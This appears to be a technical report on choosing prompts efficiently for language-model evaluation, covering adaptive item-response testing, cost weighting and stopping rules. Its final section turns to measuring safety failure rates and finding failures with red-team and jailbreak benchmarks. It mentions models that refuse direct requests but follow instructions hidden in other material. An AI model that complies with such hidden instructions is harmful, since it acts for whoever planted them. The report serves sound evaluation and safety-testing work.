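With pass-or-fail answers, a prompt adds p(1 − p)xxᵀ to the information matrix, and the pass probability p depends on θ. Krumdick and colleagues update the covariance C after each prompt to

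C − w CxxᵀC / (1 + w xᵀCx), where w = p(1 − p).

The linear model has the same update with w fixed at 1. Earlier answers affect the covariance only through w, because they change the estimate of θ and therefore of p.

In the two-prompt example from the last section, the ability has prior variance 4, and the pool has easy, medium and hard prompts. Two medium prompts leave an expected posterior variance of 1.40, and the best fixed pair, one easy and one hard, leaves 1.28. The evaluator can lower this to 1.12 by running a medium prompt first, then a hard one after a pass or an easy one after a failure.

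### The adaptive loop

The evaluator repeats a short calculation before each prompt:

1. Set θ to the prior mean and the precision matrix M to the prior precision A.
2. Calculate the pass probability p at the current θ for every prompt not yet run.
3. Give each prompt a score. For D-optimality, the score is p(1 − p) xᵀM⁻¹x. For V-optimality, it is the fall in average prediction variance, w xᵀM⁻¹BM⁻¹x / (1 + w xᵀM⁻¹x), where B is the average of xxᵀ over the target set.
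4. Run the prompt with the highest score.
5. Find the most probable θ given all the answers so far, and recalculate M at that θ.
6. Go back to step 2, and stop when the budget runs out or the estimate is precise enough.

The V score in step 3 concerns predicted log-odds. An evaluator who wants to predict pass rates should multiply each target prompt's xxᵀ by the square of that prompt's p(1 − p), because a small change in log-odds changes the pass rate by p(1 − p) times that amount.

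The first few choices depend on very little evidence. Suppose the prior mean is 0, the prior variance is 1, and the loop starts with the sharp prompt from the earlier table (a = 3, b = 1). A failure lowers the estimated ability only to about −0.1, but a pass raises it to 1.16. A system of average ability passes this prompt 5% of the time, and after such a pass the loop will choose prompts that are too hard for that system. One remedy is to delay the adaptation. *Latency-Response Theory Model* (2025) gives every model the same ten questions before choosing more by Fisher information. Another is to average each prompt's score over the plausible values of θ until more answers are in.

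### A pilot followed by one parallel batch

Running 100 prompts in sequence can take a long time. If each agent task lasts ten minutes, the loop needs almost 17 hours, whereas an evaluator with enough computers could run all the tasks at once in ten minutes. A two-stage design keeps most of that speed:

1. Run a pilot of, say, 20 prompts in parallel, chosen at random or to be informative at the prior mean.
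2. Estimate θ from the answers, and add the pilot's information to the prior precision.
3. Calculate the weights p(1 − p) at the new estimate, solve the relaxation for the remaining 80 prompts, and round the solution to a list.
4. Run the 80 prompts in parallel, and estimate θ again from all 100 answers.

The relaxation and rounding work as before, with the guarantees that hold at a guessed θ, and the pilot improves the guess. Suppose there is one ability with prior variance 1 and every prompt has x = 1. Before testing, the typical error δ is 1 and the factor exp(2δ) is 7.4. After 20 answers to prompts that the system passes half the time, the typical error is 0.41 and the factor is 2.3. After 40 such answers, the error is 0.30 and the factor is 1.8, but only 60 prompts are left to choose.

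Statisticians use similar designs to choose which records to analyse in large datasets. *Efficient subsampling for exponential family models* (2023) gives an example that selects 5,000 of 50,000 points for logistic regression, the model behind item response theory. The method makes a first estimate from a pilot sample, uses it to calculate an A-optimal design, and then selects the data points nearest to the design's ideal positions. Selecting the nearest points replaces rounding and suits a dense pool, but in a pool of a few hundred prompts, the nearest one may be far from ideal.

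How the pilot is drawn may not matter much. In the simulations of *Unweighted estimation based on optimal sample under measurement constraints* (2022), which used a pilot of 500 from 100,000 points, a simple random pilot gave about the same final error as one that balanced the two outcomes. The evaluator should still include the pilot answers in the final estimate. *More Efficient Estimation for Logistic Regression with Optimal Subsample* (2018) notes that pooling them with the later answers makes no difference in the limit of very large samples but helps in practice. If 20 of 100 prompts are used for the pilot, discarding it would waste a fifth of the answers.

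### Weighing information against cost

Krumdick and colleagues tested the loop with the V criterion on WILD, their collection of 65 models' answers to the same 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. For each held-out model, the method chose questions from 16 tasks and then predicted the model's accuracy on 112 other tasks without seeing any of its answers there. The average error was below 7 percentage points after 16 questions and below 6 after 128.

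That improvement looks small for eight times as many questions partly because noise in the measured accuracies limited how far the error could fall. Krumdick and colleagues measured each task's accuracy on 128 held-out questions. At a true accuracy of 70%, chance makes such a measurement wrong by about 3 points on average, so even a perfect prediction of the true accuracy would have shown an error of that size.

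Questions also differ in cost. For GPT-4o, an average question from a task about faulty tables costs 60 times as much as one about world religions. Krumdick and colleagues therefore divide each question's information score by the average total of input and output tokens that past models used on it. Suppose one question lowers the prediction variance by 0.05 and takes 600 tokens, while another lowers it by 0.02 and takes 100. The reductions per thousand tokens are 0.083 and 0.2, so the second question is chosen.

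This change reduced the tokens needed to reach an error of 7 points from 141,000 to 22,000. Random selection with the same statistical model needed almost 400,000. Choosing the questions that used the fewest tokens did much worse than the token-weighted rule, which skipped several low-token tasks because they were not informative enough. The weighted rule chose many questions from a miscellaneous-knowledge test that averages 120 tokens per answer, and it dropped the high-token algebra questions that the unweighted rule had often chosen. An evaluator can use dollars instead of tokens, and should then include the cost of judging the answer.

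Krumdick and colleagues also compared choosing questions one at a time, using earlier answers, with choosing them all in advance. Choosing one at a time gave lower errors for every number of questions tested except the largest, with both the V criterion and a one-ability model using Fisher information. When all the questions were chosen in advance, the one-ability model did about as well as the V criterion up to 32 questions. At 1,024 questions in this setting, a separate regression for each task did better than either.

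Modelling several abilities mattered less for a single benchmark. When the method chose 16 questions from one task and predicted accuracy on the rest of that task, the error was 5.5 points with several abilities and 5.4 with one. The main results exclude reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering, and most of the tasks are short. A trial with Claude Sonnet 4.6 found no significant loss of accuracy when the model reasoned at length, but it covered only 16 tasks.

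### Repeated tests of one agent

*Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studies an agent that answers questions about data for tens of thousands of users a month. The agent's developers test new versions on 519 questions, and each full run takes about three hours. The paper uses the results of 574 runs over 52 days. It fits its models to the first 287 runs and uses the other 287 to check how well a partial run would have predicted the full pass rate.

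The table gives the average error in percentage points. The fixed list contains questions spread evenly over the range of difficulty, and a one-ability model helps fill in the missing answers. The D-optimal method is the loop described above, with several abilities.

| Questions run | Random sample | Fixed list | Adaptive, one ability | Adaptive, D-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.48 | 7.57 | 10.94 | 5.07 |
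| 50 | 4.41 | 3.28 | 6.46 | 2.81 |
| 100 | 2.94 | 2.65 | 2.92 | 1.97 |
| 200 | 1.79 | 1.40 | 1.37 | 1.03 |
| 300 | 1.18 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.58 |

The D-optimal loop had a lower error than random sampling at every budget. With 100 questions, it was nearly as accurate as random sampling with 200. But when the model assumed a single ability, adaptive selection was worse than random sampling from 10 to 50 questions. The one-ability model treats all questions as equally discriminating, so the rule keeps picking questions whose difficulty is close to the current ability estimate. The D-optimal rule also favors questions about abilities that earlier questions did not cover, and She and Lin think this probably explains its advantage.

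Some of the improvement down each column would occur with any method, because the full pass rate includes the questions already run. After 200 questions, 38.5% of the answers are known exactly. Krumdick and colleagues avoid this by checking predictions only against questions withheld from the method.

She and Lin also tried a simpler method, skipping questions with a stable record and reusing the usual answer. At 40% of a full run, its error was 4.4 points, more than twice that of random sampling. The D-optimal loop also tends to skip predictable questions, but its predictions for them change with the estimated abilities, while a stored answer stays the same even when the agent changes.

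### Deciding when to stop

*Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of these methods, points out that choosing good questions doesn't determine how many to ask. The usual rule is to stop when the standard error of the estimated ability falls below a threshold. This standard error is one over the square root of the accumulated information.

*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* sets the threshold at the average gap in ability between neighbouring models on a public leaderboard. For each of six benchmarks, its method, Fluid Benchmarking, fits a one-ability model to the results of 102 language models. The paper uses it to track other language models during training. When one of these models was tested on HellaSwag, a common-sense benchmark, the rule needed about 20 questions early in training and more than 80 midway through.

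In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) used far more past results. Their system, ATLAS, estimates its question parameters from the results of 3,467 to 4,680 models per benchmark. It picks each question at random from the five with the most Fisher information, which prevents it from relying too much on one type of question. It stops when the standard error falls to a chosen threshold (0.1, 0.2 or 0.3), but always asks between 30 and 500 questions.

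With the 0.1 threshold, ATLAS needed an average of 41 of the 5,600 HellaSwag questions. Its ability estimates differed from those based on all 5,600 by 0.157 on average, compared with 0.240 for 100 random questions. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, it used 48 questions and had an error of 0.064, compared with 0.103 for random questions.

The stopping rule seems to understate the error on HellaSwag. If the standard error were 0.1, the average error would be about 0.08, half of what Li, Tang and colleagues found. A standard error of 0.1 requires a total information of 100, or an average of at least 2.4 per question on a 41-question test. Under the two-parameter formula, that takes a discrimination above 3. The loop favors questions with high estimated discrimination, including those whose discrimination the fit has overestimated, so overstated information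 is a likely cause. An evaluator can check a stopping rule by replaying the loop on past systems and comparing the standard errors it reports with the actual errors.

Parameters fitted to older systems are also less reliable for newer ones. On the science test ARC, Li, Tang and colleagues fitted ATLAS to models released before May 2024 and tested it on 322 later ones. With the 0.1 threshold, the average error in ability was 0.126, compared with 0.084 when they split the models at random. The error in predicted accuracy was 4.4 percentage points, compared with 3.2 for the random split.

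The problem is worse for a system stronger than any in the old results. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* explains that questions every past model failed all get the same maximum difficulty. The loop soon reaches these questions when it tests a stronger model, but their difficulty estimates don't show which are harder. The paper recommends refitting the estimates regularly with new results.

### How much of the gain comes from selection

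These methods both select questions and use a statistical model to turn the answers into an estimate. The model often predicts the answers to questions the evaluator did not ask, and it can do this from a random sample too. She and Lin's comparison of 1.97 with 2.94 points mixes the effect of selecting questions with the effect of using a model, because their random baseline is a plain pass rate computed without one.

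The loop needs such a model. It tends to select questions that the system passes about half the time, so the plain pass rate on those questions would be near 50% for both strong and weak systems.

Two studies separate the effect of question selection from the effect of the model used to estimate scores. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* includes an intermediate method that draws questions at random but scores them with the fitted one-ability model. Li, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Active Evaluation Acquisition for Efficient LLM Benchmarking*, report a similar comparison for a selection rule trained by reinforcement learning. Their prediction model is a neural process, a network that predicts the remaining scores from the scores seen so far and the prompts' embeddings.

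In the table, lower values are better. Rank distance measures how far apart a model's ranks are on two benchmarks that test the same skill. Jumpiness measures how much a model's score moves up and down between successive training checkpoints. The other rows give the error in the benchmark score, in percentage points.

| Measure and number of prompts | Random, plain average | Random, with model | Selected, with model |
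|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid: rank distance, 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| Fluid: rank distance, 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| Fluid: jumpiness, 100 | 19.8 | 17.8 | 6.1 |
| Neural process: MMLU, 100 | 4.2 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Neural process: HELM-Lite, 200 | 7.9 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| Neural process: AlpacaEval, 100 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Neural process: Chatbot Arena, 40 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 3.4 |

For most of these measures, the statistical model contributes more than the selection does. On MMLU, it accounts for 2.4 points of the 2.9-point drop in error. An evaluator with good past results should therefore fit a model and apply it to a random sample before building an adaptive system. The exception is jumpiness, where selection provides 85% of the improvement, so a developer who wants to see whether a model is still improving between checkpoints has more reason to select questions adaptively. On Chatbot Arena, where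 people compare answers from pairs of models, the prediction model, which had data on only six models, made the results from the random sample worse.

Li, Tang and colleagues also isolated the effect of selection by using the same method to reconstruct accuracy from answers to the questions ATLAS selected and to 100 random ones. On the commonsense test WinoGrande, the error was 4.8 points with 70 selected questions and 4.9 with 100 random ones. On HellaSwag, it was 2.0 with 41 selected questions and 2.4 with 100 random ones. On TruthfulQA, 48 selected questions did slightly worse than 100 random ones, with errors of 2.3 and 2.1. Selection therefore saved roughly a third to a half of the questions on these tests. The paper's headline saving of up to 90% is relative to running the whole benchmark.

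She and Lin combined their several-ability model with fixed lists made by clustering questions with similar past results, but did not apply it to random samples. With 50 questions, the clustered list had an error of 2.77 points, slightly below the adaptive loop's 2.81. With 100 questions, the error was 2.46 for the clustered list and 1.97 for the adaptive loop, and with 200 it was 2.12 and 1.03. Adaptive selection clearly helped with 100 and 200 questions, at least compared with this kind of fixed list, which was worse than random sampling at 200 questions.

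**Learned selection rules.** Li, Ma and colleagues train a selection rule on the complete results of past models instead of using an explicit information formula. At each step, the rule picks a prompt, receives the score, and is rewarded by how much the average prediction error on the remaining prompts falls. After training, choosing a prompt takes one pass through a network, however large the pool is.

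The learned rule had the lowest error on all five benchmarks. Choosing the prompt with the most uncertain score did badly, as did choosing the one with the highest estimated information gain. Li, Ma and colleagues report that both rules failed to explore the pool. Since She and Lin's D-optimal rule worked well, the problem may be the neural process's uncertainty estimates more than the goal of maximizing information gain.

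A learned rule depends on the prediction model it was trained with. When Li, Ma and colleagues scored the rule's 100 MMLU prompts with an item response model instead of the neural process, the error rose from 1.3 to 2.8 points. With the same item response model, a fixed list made by clustering had an error of 2.2 points. The rule also needs many past results, which for MMLU came from 1,000 models. It still did best on new prompts with no past scores and on models from unfamiliar families, though it needed more prompts to reach the same accuracy on those families. An evaluator with a few dozen past systems is probably better off with an explicit criterion.

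### When a fixed list is better

The D-optimal loop had the lowest errors overall in She and Lin's study, but the team deployed fixed lists of 100, 200, 300 or 400 questions spread over the range of difficulty. The evaluation system runs questions in parallel, and an adaptive test would have had to wait for answers and keep track of each run's estimated abilities. With a fixed list, developers know the workload in advance and can see which questions a new version fails. The fixed lists were less accurate by 0.7 points at 100 questions and 0.4 points at 200.

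She and Lin ran further checks on the fixed lists that they did not run on the adaptive test. They applied the lists, without refitting, to 299 runs of agents from five other families. With 200 questions, the error was 1.47 points, compared with 1.86 for random sampling, although the benefit varied between families. A list built from 14 runs on a single day was as accurate at 200 questions as one built from all 287 earlier runs. They recommend refitting after major changes to the agent and running the full benchmark from time to time.

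The need to compare systems is often the strongest reason to use a fixed list. In ATLAS, two models typically share only 11% to 23% of their questions, so a difference between their scores depends on the fitted difficulties being right. A shared list also removes noise that both systems have in common. In the linear model, suppose half the noise variance comes from quirks of the prompts that affect two versions of an agent equally. The difference between their average scores then has variance 1/k if both answer the same k prompts, and 2/k if each answers a separate set of k prompts. Adaptive selection would have to double the information per prompt to match the precision of the shared list.

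A fixed list is the better choice for a small budget when the response model is crude or the evaluator already knows roughly how strong the system is. The fixed list from She and Lin beat one-ability adaptive testing at every budget up to 150 questions. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, by contrast, one-ability adaptive testing improved rank distance most at 10 questions. The difference may come from the systems being tested. A model in training goes from near-random answers to competent ones, so no single set of ten questions suits every checkpoint. Versions of one mature agent have similar abilities, so the same medium-difficulty questions are informative for all of them.

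Adaptive selection also needs fitted difficulties and prompt vectors, which a new benchmark doesn't have. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) adds that safety-critical tests may require comprehensive coverage, which is a reason to keep prompts that seem uninformative. The paper's method for deciding when to stop collecting data needs no fitted question parameters, so evaluators can use it with prompts in a fixed or random order.

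The two-stage design can combine both approaches. The evaluator can give every system the same 50 prompts as a pilot, compare the systems directly on those, and then choose another 50 for each system to measure its abilities more precisely. The prompts within each batch run in parallel. The evaluator can also use the shared prompts to check the fitted model, since its predictions for them should match the answers about equally well for every system.

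## Safety and red-team prompts: measuring a failure rate and finding failures

A safety evaluator may want to rank systems, estimate how often one system fails over a stated population of requests, or find requests that make it fail. Each goal calls for different prompts. Suppose a pool has 1,000 requests, and a failure is an unsafe answer. One system fails 0.1% of the time on each of 900 ordinary requests, 30% on each of 80 borderline requests, and 95% on each of 20 hard requests. Other systems fail at the same rates on the ordinary and hard requests but at different rates on the borderline ones.

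To rank the systems, the evaluator should run the borderline requests. To find failures, they should start with the hard requests, since 20 runs would produce about 19 failures. However, 19 failures of one kind may be less useful than five different ones. To estimate the failure rate, they need all three groups. The rate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.08 × 30% + 0.02 × 95%, or about 4.4%, whereas running only the hard requests and averaging the results would give 95%. With 100 runs, the most precise estimate comes from about 41 ordinary, 53 borderline and 6 hard requests, with each group's result weighted by its share of the pool.

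The 4.4% figure also applies only to this pool. Red-team prompts, which people or programs write to provoke unsafe behaviour, are usually much harder than what ordinary users send, so a failure rate is hard to interpret without a description of the population of prompts it was measured on.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

If a system fails on 1 in 1,000 requests, the chance that 100 random requests show no failure is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. A test with no failures is therefore weak evidence that the failure rate is low. At 95% confidence, 100 requests without a failure rule out only rates above 1 − 0.05^(1/100), which is about 3%. At that rate, a service that answers a million requests a day would have about 30,000 failures a day.

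For larger samples, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of requests, so ruling out rates above 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 requests without a failure. A Bayesian evaluator with a uniform prior gets a similar limit, which is 2.9% after 100 requests without a failure. The choice of prior makes a large difference when the data contain no failures. For the same 100 requests, a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, which favours rates near 0 and 1, gives a limit of 1.9%.

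Selecting prompts helps if the evaluator knows where the failures are. Suppose 0.1% of requests cause failures, and all of those requests come from one tenth of the population. A random sample of 100 requests from that tenth would show at least one failure 63% of the time. If it showed none, the 95% upper bound on the overall failure rate would be about 0.3%, compared with 3% for a clean sample of 100 from the whole population. But the lower bound assumes that the other nine tenths contain no failures, which the sample does not test.

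### Ranking systems on safety benchmarks

In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) studied six safety benchmarks, with results from 29 to 82 language models on each. They fitted the two-parameter model, counting a safe answer as a pass, so θ represents a language model's tendency to answer safely as a single number.

Scores on some of these benchmarks bunch near the ceiling. On Anthropic Red Team, a set of 1,000 adversarial prompts, 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95. Their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06, which Spagliardi and colleagues present as finer resolution among the safest models. But spreading the scores over a wider scale adds no evidence. A model that scores 0.957 fails 43 prompts and one that scores 0.999 fails one, so the raw scores already show a clear difference. Models that score 0.998 and 0.999 differ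 by a single answer, which is too little to rank them reliably on either scale.

They tested the adaptive loop, which picks the prompt with the most Fisher information at the current estimate, and several ways of building a fixed subset. The most successful fixed subset based on item response theory came from a greedy rule. At each step, it adds the prompt that most reduces

Σₘ 1/√(Σⱼ Iⱼ(θₘ)),

where the inner sum is the information that the selected prompts provide about model m. Each term is the standard error of one training model's ability, so the rule minimises the summed standard errors.

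This greedy rule is close to A-optimality. If we treat each training model's ability as a separate coordinate, the covariance matrix is diagonal, and its entries are the squares of these standard errors. A-optimality minimises the sum of the squares, which gives more weight to badly measured models. Suppose two models have standard errors of 1 and 2. One prompt would lower the first to 0.33, and another would lower the second to 1.49. The greedy rule selects the first prompt, because it reduces the sum of standard errors by 0.67 instead of 0.51. A-optimality selects the second, because it reduces the summed variance by 1.78 instead of 0.89.

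The table shows how many prompts the adaptive method needed before its ranking of ten held-out models reached a Spearman correlation of 0.90 with the full benchmark's ranking. The last three columns give the correlations with that many prompts. SafetyBench and WMDP use multiple-choice questions.

| Benchmark | Prompts in full | Prompts needed | Saving | Adaptive | Greedy fixed subset | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
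| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 99.9% | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 95% | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 96% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 80% | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 94% | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | over 3,000 | none shown | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

Adaptive selection made no difference on HarmBench. On SafetyBench, it helped with very small subsets, but random selection reached a correlation of 0.90 with about 556 prompts, while the adaptive method had still not reached it with 3,000. Even on AIR-Bench, 38 random prompts gave a correlation of 0.93, so random selection achieves most of the 99.9% saving. The 0.90 target is also rather loose, since a subset that swapped the first model with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on through all ten would still have a correlation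 of 0.94.

None of these results shows that a small subset can estimate a failure rate. If three systems fail on 0.1%, 1% and 5% of all prompts and on 20%, 40% and 60% of a subset, the subset ranks them correctly but overstates their failure rates. The selection methods favour prompts on which models disagree, so the failure rate on those prompts will often be far from the overall rate. Spagliardi and colleagues discarded every prompt with almost no variation between models when they built the fixed subsets. A prompt that every model fails doesn't help to rank them, but it counts towards each model's failure rate, and an evaluator looking for failures would want it most.

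An evaluator could use the fitted model to predict a failure rate from an estimated ability, but the study reports only rank correlations for its subsets. The prediction would also depend on safety being a single trait. Spagliardi and colleagues point out that a model may refuse direct harmful requests and still be vulnerable to instructions hidden in other material.

### ProEval: one model for both remaining goals

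ProEval, Huang and colleagues' method, uses the same statistical model to estimate a failure rate and to look for failures, but a different rule for selecting prompts in each task. It gives each prompt x a score f(x), 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. Before testing, it models the unknown scores as a Gaussian process, so the scores of any set of prompts have a joint Gaussian distribution. The process has a mean μ(x), the expected score of prompt x, and a kernel k(x, x′), the covariance between the scores of x and x′. Both come from past systems' results, or from text embeddings where no results exist.

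After the evaluator runs a set of prompts X and sees scores y, the updated mean and covariance are

μₜ(x) = μ(x) + k(x, X) K⁻¹ (y − μ(X))

kₜ(x, x′) = k(x, x′) − k(x, X) K⁻¹ k(X, x′),

where K is the covariance matrix of the scores on X, with the noise variance added to its diagonal. For example, suppose prompts A and B each have an expected failure score of 0.2 and a variance of 0.16, their covariance is 0.1, and the noise variance is 0.04. A failure on A raises the expected score on B to 0.2 + (0.1/0.2) × 0.8 = 0.6. A success lowers it to 0.1. In both cases, the variance of B falls to 0.11. When the kernel is the dot product of two prompt vectors, this is the linear-Gaussian model from the start of the report, written in terms of prompts instead of abilities.

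**Estimating the rate.** The failure rate is the average of f over a target set of prompts. ProEval's estimate is the average of μₜ, and its variance is the average of kₜ over all pairs of target prompts. The selection rule runs the prompt that reduces this variance the most. For prompt x, the reduction is

(average covariance between x and the target prompts)² / (kₜ(x, x) + noise variance).

This is greedy c-optimality, with the average prompt vector as c. It favours prompts whose results are informative about many other prompts, whether or not the system is likely to fail on them. As in the linear-Gaussian model, the evaluator can calculate the whole list of prompts before testing and run them in parallel.

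Huang and colleagues used this rule in the nine-dataset test of Gemini 2.5 Flash described earlier, with 7 to 20 prompts per dataset. The table gives the average error in the estimated failure rate, in percentage points. The columns with a model use vectors from past scores.

| Datasets | Random, plain average | Random, with model | Selected, with model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five reasoning and knowledge datasets | 5.6 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
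| Four safety datasets | 8.1 | 3.0 | 2.2 |

As with the adaptive methods, the statistical model accounts for more of the improvement than prompt selection does. Selection reduced the error on seven datasets and slightly increased it on two safety datasets, DICES and ToxicChat. The selection rule always picks the same prompts, so each result with selection comes from a single run, and small differences mean little.

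In the safety datasets, the model under test rates conversations, comments or images, and a failure is a disagreement with human safety ratings. The datasets therefore do not measure whether the model itself behaves unsafely. A model could be a poor judge of comments and still refuse harmful requests, or be a good judge and comply with them.

The method depends heavily on the new system resembling past ones. With vectors from past scores, it beat the plain average of a random sample on all nine datasets for GPT-5. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, which Huang and colleagues identify as an outlier in one of their checks, it did worse than the plain average on four of seven datasets. They prove a bound on the error from estimating the prior, but the bound is informative only if the number of past systems grows faster than the number of prompts. A developer with thousands of saved training checkpoints may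 meet that condition, but these experiments, with 16 models in total, did not.

Rare failures are a particular problem because a prior built from past scores treats any prompt that every past system answered safely as certain to be safe. A new system could fail on thousands of these prompts without changing the estimate. The Gaussian assumption is also least suitable here, since an interval around an estimated rate of 0.1% can easily include negative rates. Huang and colleagues tried a version designed for pass-or-fail scores, but its error on StrategyQA was 16.5 points.

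**Finding failures.** The second rule gives each prompt the value

kₜ(x, x) if μₜ(x) + β√kₜ(x, x) ≥ λ, and 0 otherwise.

The threshold λ is the score that counts as a failure, and β sets how cautious the rule is. The evaluator runs the prompt with the highest value, which is the most uncertain of those that will probably fail. Suppose λ is 0.5, β is 0, and three prompts have expected scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 with standard deviations of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.45. The rule excludes the third prompt and picks the second. The first is more likely to fail, but its result is predictable and would reveal little about where else the system fails. With β = 1, the third prompt also qualifies, and the rule picks it because it is the most uncertain. The rule depends on μₜ, which changes with each answer, so the evaluator cannot calculate the full list of prompts in advance.

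With 100 prompts from the pool and embedding-based kernels, the rule found failures of Gemini 2.5 Flash on 48% of StrategyQA questions and 30% of GSM8K school mathematics problems. Random selection found them on 17% and 7%. The failures the rule found were slightly less varied. Huang and colleagues tested failure finding only on these two reasoning tasks, so the rule's performance on harmful requests is unknown.

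### Repeated runs and hidden failures

A system that samples its answers can refuse a request nine times and comply on the tenth. If the system fails on a prompt with probability p on each run, the chance of seeing no failure in N independent runs is (1 − p)ᴺ. At a failure rate of 1%, the chance of seeing no failure is 95% in five runs and 22% in 150 runs.

Extra runs can reveal many more failing prompts without changing the estimated rate. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) ran each of the 5,694 AIR-Bench prompts 5 times on two small models, then 150 times in a separate test.

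| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, 5 runs per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe answers, 150 runs per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts seen to fail, 5 runs | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts seen to fail, 150 runs | 1,554 | 290 |

Most of the 150 runs were unnecessary for estimating the failure rate over these prompts, but they helped identify which prompts can fail. Five runs missed about half of the failing prompts that 150 runs found for Qwen, and more than two thirds of those found for Gemma.

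Broadwater and Broadwater then asked which apparently safe prompts to run more times. They trained a classifier on the results of the first five runs, using each prompt's embedding and linguistic features, and ranked the prompts that had not yet failed. The top 10% contained 25% of Qwen's hidden failures and 19% of Gemma's, compared with the 10% expected from a random choice. Ranking by similarity to known failures needs no classifier and did nearly as well for Qwen, with 24%.

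Judge errors matter more with this many runs. If a judge wrongly flags one safe answer in 1,000, a prompt that never fails still has a 14% chance of appearing to fail at least once in 150 runs. The automatic judge in this study agreed with a human on 80% of the 200 answers checked. Some of the hidden failures may therefore be false alarms, and an evaluator should read the flagged answers before counting them.

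**Deciding which prompt to run again.** *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides a budget of runs among a fixed list of prompts. Each prompt has its own unknown pass rate, with a Beta(a, b) prior. After r passes and s failures, the posterior is Beta(a + r, b + s). The method treats the pass rates as independent, so it needs neither prompt vectors nor data from past systems, but a failure on one prompt doesn't change the estimated pass rate of a similar one.

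The method estimates how many prompts have a pass rate above a threshold ν. If γ is the posterior probability that a prompt's pass rate is at most ν, that prompt contributes γ(1 − γ) to the variance of this number. Before each run, the method calculates how much one more answer to each prompt is expected to reduce that prompt's γ(1 − γ), and runs the prompt with the largest expected reduction.

Suppose ν is 0.8 and the priors are uniform. A prompt with five passes and no failures has γ = 0.26, so its contribution is 0.193. Another run would lower that to 0.177 on average. A prompt with two passes and three failures has γ = 0.98, since its pass rate is almost certainly below the threshold. Another run would lower its contribution by only 0.0002, so the prompt with five passes gets the next run.

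Kher and colleagues compared this greedy rule with giving every prompt the same number of runs. The table shows how much of the budget the greedy rule saved while matching the accuracy that equal division reached with the full budget. JailbreakBench has 100 harmful requests, and a refusal counts as a pass. GAIA contains web-search questions, and ALFWorld contains household tasks in a simulated environment. For MT-Bench, a pass means that a judge preferred one model's answer to another's. A dash means that the greedy rule either never reached equal division's full-budget accuracy or did not keep it.

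| Threshold ν | JailbreakBench | GAIA | ALFWorld | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 84% | 60% | 40% | 30% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 47% | 27% | 52% |
| 0.8 | 54% | 40% | 20% | 60% |
| 0.9 | – | 40% | 47% | – |
| 0.95 | 0% | 67% | 40% | 74% |

The JailbreakBench result at the 0.95 threshold follows from the number of trials needed to confirm that failures are rare. With a uniform prior, an evaluator needs 13 refusals in a row to be 95% sure that a refusal rate is above 0.8, but 58 to be as sure that it is above 0.95. The tested model, GPT-4o mini, refused nearly every prompt almost every time. At the lower threshold, the method can soon classify those prompts and focus on the few that remain uncertain. At the higher threshold, nearly every prompt stays uncertain for a long time, so choosing which to test next makes little difference. Safety evaluators will usually want high thresholds, where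 the method helped least on JailbreakBench.

The savings on the agent tasks also depend on how accuracy is measured. Kher and colleagues measured error against the posterior from all the stored answers. On this measure, after an average of ten runs per prompt, equal division had about three times the greedy rule's error on GAIA and ALFWorld. When error was measured against a direct count of prompts whose observed pass rate exceeded the threshold, equal division's error was only 11% larger on GAIA and 2% larger on ALFWorld. That count is noisy with 20 stored answers per prompt, so the true advantage is hard to determine.

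The same posteriors also give an estimate of the worst prompt's pass rate. On JailbreakBench, there was a 90% probability that the model refused at least one prompt less than 2% of the time. A single run could show that the model failed on that prompt, but not that it fails almost every time. With few runs per prompt, however, this estimate can be far too pessimistic. If 100 prompts each pass all five of their runs, independent uniform priors imply that the worst prompt's pass rate is probably below 44%. A prior that let the prompts share information would avoid this.

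When a single prompt has a very low failure probability, estimating it by plain repetition takes too many runs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples from an altered model that fails more often, then corrects for the difference, a technique called importance sampling. If an unsafe answer has probability 0.001 under the real model and 0.1 under the altered one, each occurrence counts as 0.01 of a failure. The paper reports that this needs 5% as many samples as plain repetition. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model but periodically shift the budget towards partly written answers that seem more likely to end in the rare event. Both methods produce examples of failures and estimate how probable failure is, two tasks that *Estimating Rare Events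 in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes.

### Failures outside the pool

The approximation factor compares a selection only with other selections from the same pool. Suppose every prompt in a pool is in English, and the system fails on 30% of requests in Portuguese, which make up 2% of its use. Those requests add 0.6 percentage points to the failure rate in use. An evaluator could select English prompts with a factor of 1.02 and still learn nothing about the failures in Portuguese. If θ has no coordinate for Portuguese, the posterior variance will not show the gap either.

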